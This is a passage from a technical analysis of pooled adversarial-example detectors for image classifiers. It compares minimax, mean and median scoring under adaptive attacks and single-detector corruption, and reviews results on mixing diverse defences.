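| Gini | 36.2% | 99.6% |
| Pool | 54.6% | 73.0% |

The pool scored 18.4 points higher than its best member, which supports the claim that it does more than copy that member. But its score of 54.6% is close to chance, and catching 95% of attacked images would mean rejecting 73% of natural ones.

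Under MEAD, a pool of detectors can do much better than any of its members because the members may miss different attacked versions of the same image. Suppose two detectors give one version scores of 0.9 and 0.2, give a second version 0.2 and 0.9, and both give a natural image 0.3. Each detector scores one attacked version below the natural image, so each fails. The minimax rule gives both versions 0.56 and the natural image 0.30, so the pool succeeds. The mean would also succeed, with 0.55 for each version, so the gain over the best member isn't evidence for the minimax weights in particular.

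The papers do not make clear whether the researchers generated new attacks against the retrained networks. If the attacks still targeted the original ones, 54.6% would be too optimistic, because a real attacker would adapt to the new detectors as well.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks, targets only the classifier. In the L∞ group at 0.25, the pool's AUROC was 76.8% against AutoAttack but 36.5% against attacks that targeted all its detectors.

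Results for the other norms depend on the budget. At an L1 budget of 10, the pool detected AutoAttack better than the usual MEAD group, with an AUROC of 67.1% against 56.8%. It did worse on AutoAttack at an L1 budget of 40 (73.6% against 92.1%) and at an L2 budget of 2 (76.1% against 91.9%). The pool's AUROC was at least 57% in every AutoAttack group, so a defender who tested only with AutoAttack would greatly underestimate what an informed attacker could do.

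### One corrupted detector

An attacker might also tamper with a detector directly. In the 2023 version, Granese and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that a malicious actor could poison some of the detectors and drastically reduce the pool's reliability. They warn against using the method without checking the detectors' quality. Checking them is hard in the setting of the 2024 version, where the defender has no data for testing them.

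The minimax rule is particularly vulnerable to a single corrupted detector because it depends only on the lowest and highest scores. Suppose three detectors give an attacked image a score of 0.9 and a fourth, corrupted detector gives it 0. The minimax score is 0.41 and the mean is 0.675, so with a threshold of 0.5, only the mean detects the attack.

A pool that flags inputs with a minimax score above 0.5 never raises an alarm if one detector always returns 0. If one detector always returns 1 instead, the score is above 0.5 unless another detector returns exactly 0, so the pool flags almost every input.

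A lower threshold can undo some of this damage. If the three working detectors give a natural image 0.05 and the corrupted one gives it 0, the minimax score is 0.02, far below the attacked image's 0.41. With one detector stuck at 0, the minimax rule ranks images by the highest score from the others, just as the maximum would. A defender who can use natural images to set a new threshold could therefore keep using the pool, but would first have to notice the problem.

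When a detector fails to respond, recording its score as 0 has the same effect as corruption. In the example, recording it as 0.5 gives a minimax score of 0.72, and leaving the detector out gives 0.90. Leaving it out is safer when an attack might have caused the failure, and the system should also report the fault.

Like the median, a trimmed mean resists a single bad score. It discards an equal number of the lowest and highest scores and averages the rest. With four detectors and one score discarded at each end, it equals the median, since both average the middle two scores.

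| Scores | Situation | Minimax | Mean | Median or trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0 | Attack, one detector silenced | 0.41 | 0.675 | 0.90 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 1 | Natural image, one detector stuck at 1 | 0.55 | 0.288 | 0.05 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.99 | Attack, only one specialist recognises it | 0.54 | 0.285 | 0.05 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.99, 0.99 | Attack, two specialists recognise it | 0.54 | 0.520 | 0.52 |

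The median handles the first two situations correctly but misses the attack that only one specialist recognises. Any rule that uses only the scores has this limitation, because a corrupted detector's false alarm can produce the same scores as a specialist's correct warning. A rule that ignores the false alarm must then ignore the correct warning too.

A defender can avoid this conflict by having at least two detectors for each kind of attack, as in the last row. The median then catches the attack at a threshold of 0.5 and still tolerates one bad score when the other three agree. In a pool of five, however, three detectors would have to recognise the attack for the median to catch it. None of these rules helps against an attack that fools every detector.

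### When diversity helps

By 2017, researchers had found that combining several weak defences does not necessarily produce a strong one. More recent work examines when a combination does help. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) combined classifiers with different defences, including adversarial training, random image transformations and unusual network designs. One version flags an input as adversarial when the classifiers' vote for the most popular class is tied, although none of them is a dedicated detector.

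Each defence was first tested on attacks made against the others. Two adversarially trained networks correctly classified over 99% of the images made to fool a classifier that applies one random transformation. That classifier correctly classified only 18.6% of the images made to fool a version of itself with ten transformations. Similar defences therefore tend to fail together. The four small networks in the minimax pool are similar in the same way, so they may also fail together.

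Mahmood and colleagues then treated the choice of defence as a game. The defender picks a group of defences at random, using the probabilities that give the best guaranteed result, and the attacker picks an attack. Suppose defence 1 stops 20% of attack A and 90% of attack B, while defence 2 stops 90% of A and 20% of B. Either defence alone guarantees only 20%, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees 55%. The minimax rule for detectors does not use random choice.

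Random selection is less useful if the attacker can keep trying. An image that fools only one of the two defences has a 50% chance of getting through on one attempt and an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three. Using the same defence for repeated submissions would reduce this problem.

The table gives the average of accuracy on natural images and the share of attacks stopped. In the first two rows, the attacker uses one attack for all images. In the last two, the attacker picks the most effective attack for each image.

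| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence, one attack for all images | 83.15% | 47.25% |
| Pool that flags ties, one attack for all images | 88.55% | 56.60% |
| Best pool with equal selection probabilities, attack chosen per image | 57.55% | 38.05% |
| Pool that flags ties, attack chosen per image | 76.00% | 46.75% |

On CIFAR-10, the pool that flags ties stopped 18 percentage points more attacks than the best single defence, but its accuracy on natural images was 7.2 points lower. Groups of up to two defences did as well as groups of up to eight, so a second, different defence provided most of the benefit. Each attack result comes from only 200 test images, but chance alone can't explain an 18-point gain.

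The evidence is weaker for attackers who choose the best attack for each image. Mahmood and colleagues did not test single defences against such attackers, so it is unclear whether the pool would still outperform a single defence. The attacks they tested also targeted at most two defences at a time, even though some pools had eight. The results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who targets the whole pool, which was the most damaging case for the minimax pool.

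Adding defences to an ensemble can make it weaker. When Mahmood and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of randomly selected defences on Tiny-ImageNet, the share of attacks stopped fell from 26% with one defence to 18% with five. They suggest that vulnerable defences gave wrong classes enough confidence to outweigh the other defences. Vulnerable detectors can likewise outweigh the others when their scores are averaged.

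Flagging inputs on which the detectors disagree may be a better way to use their diversity. Most natural images should get low scores from every detector, so a mixture of very low and very high scores is suspicious. With a threshold somewhat below 0.5, the minimax rule already flags such mixtures. But attackers can also adapt to flagging disagreement. Against a pool of undefended classifiers that flags ties, an attack designed around the flagging rule succeeded 24.4 percentage points more often than standard attacks adapted to several models.
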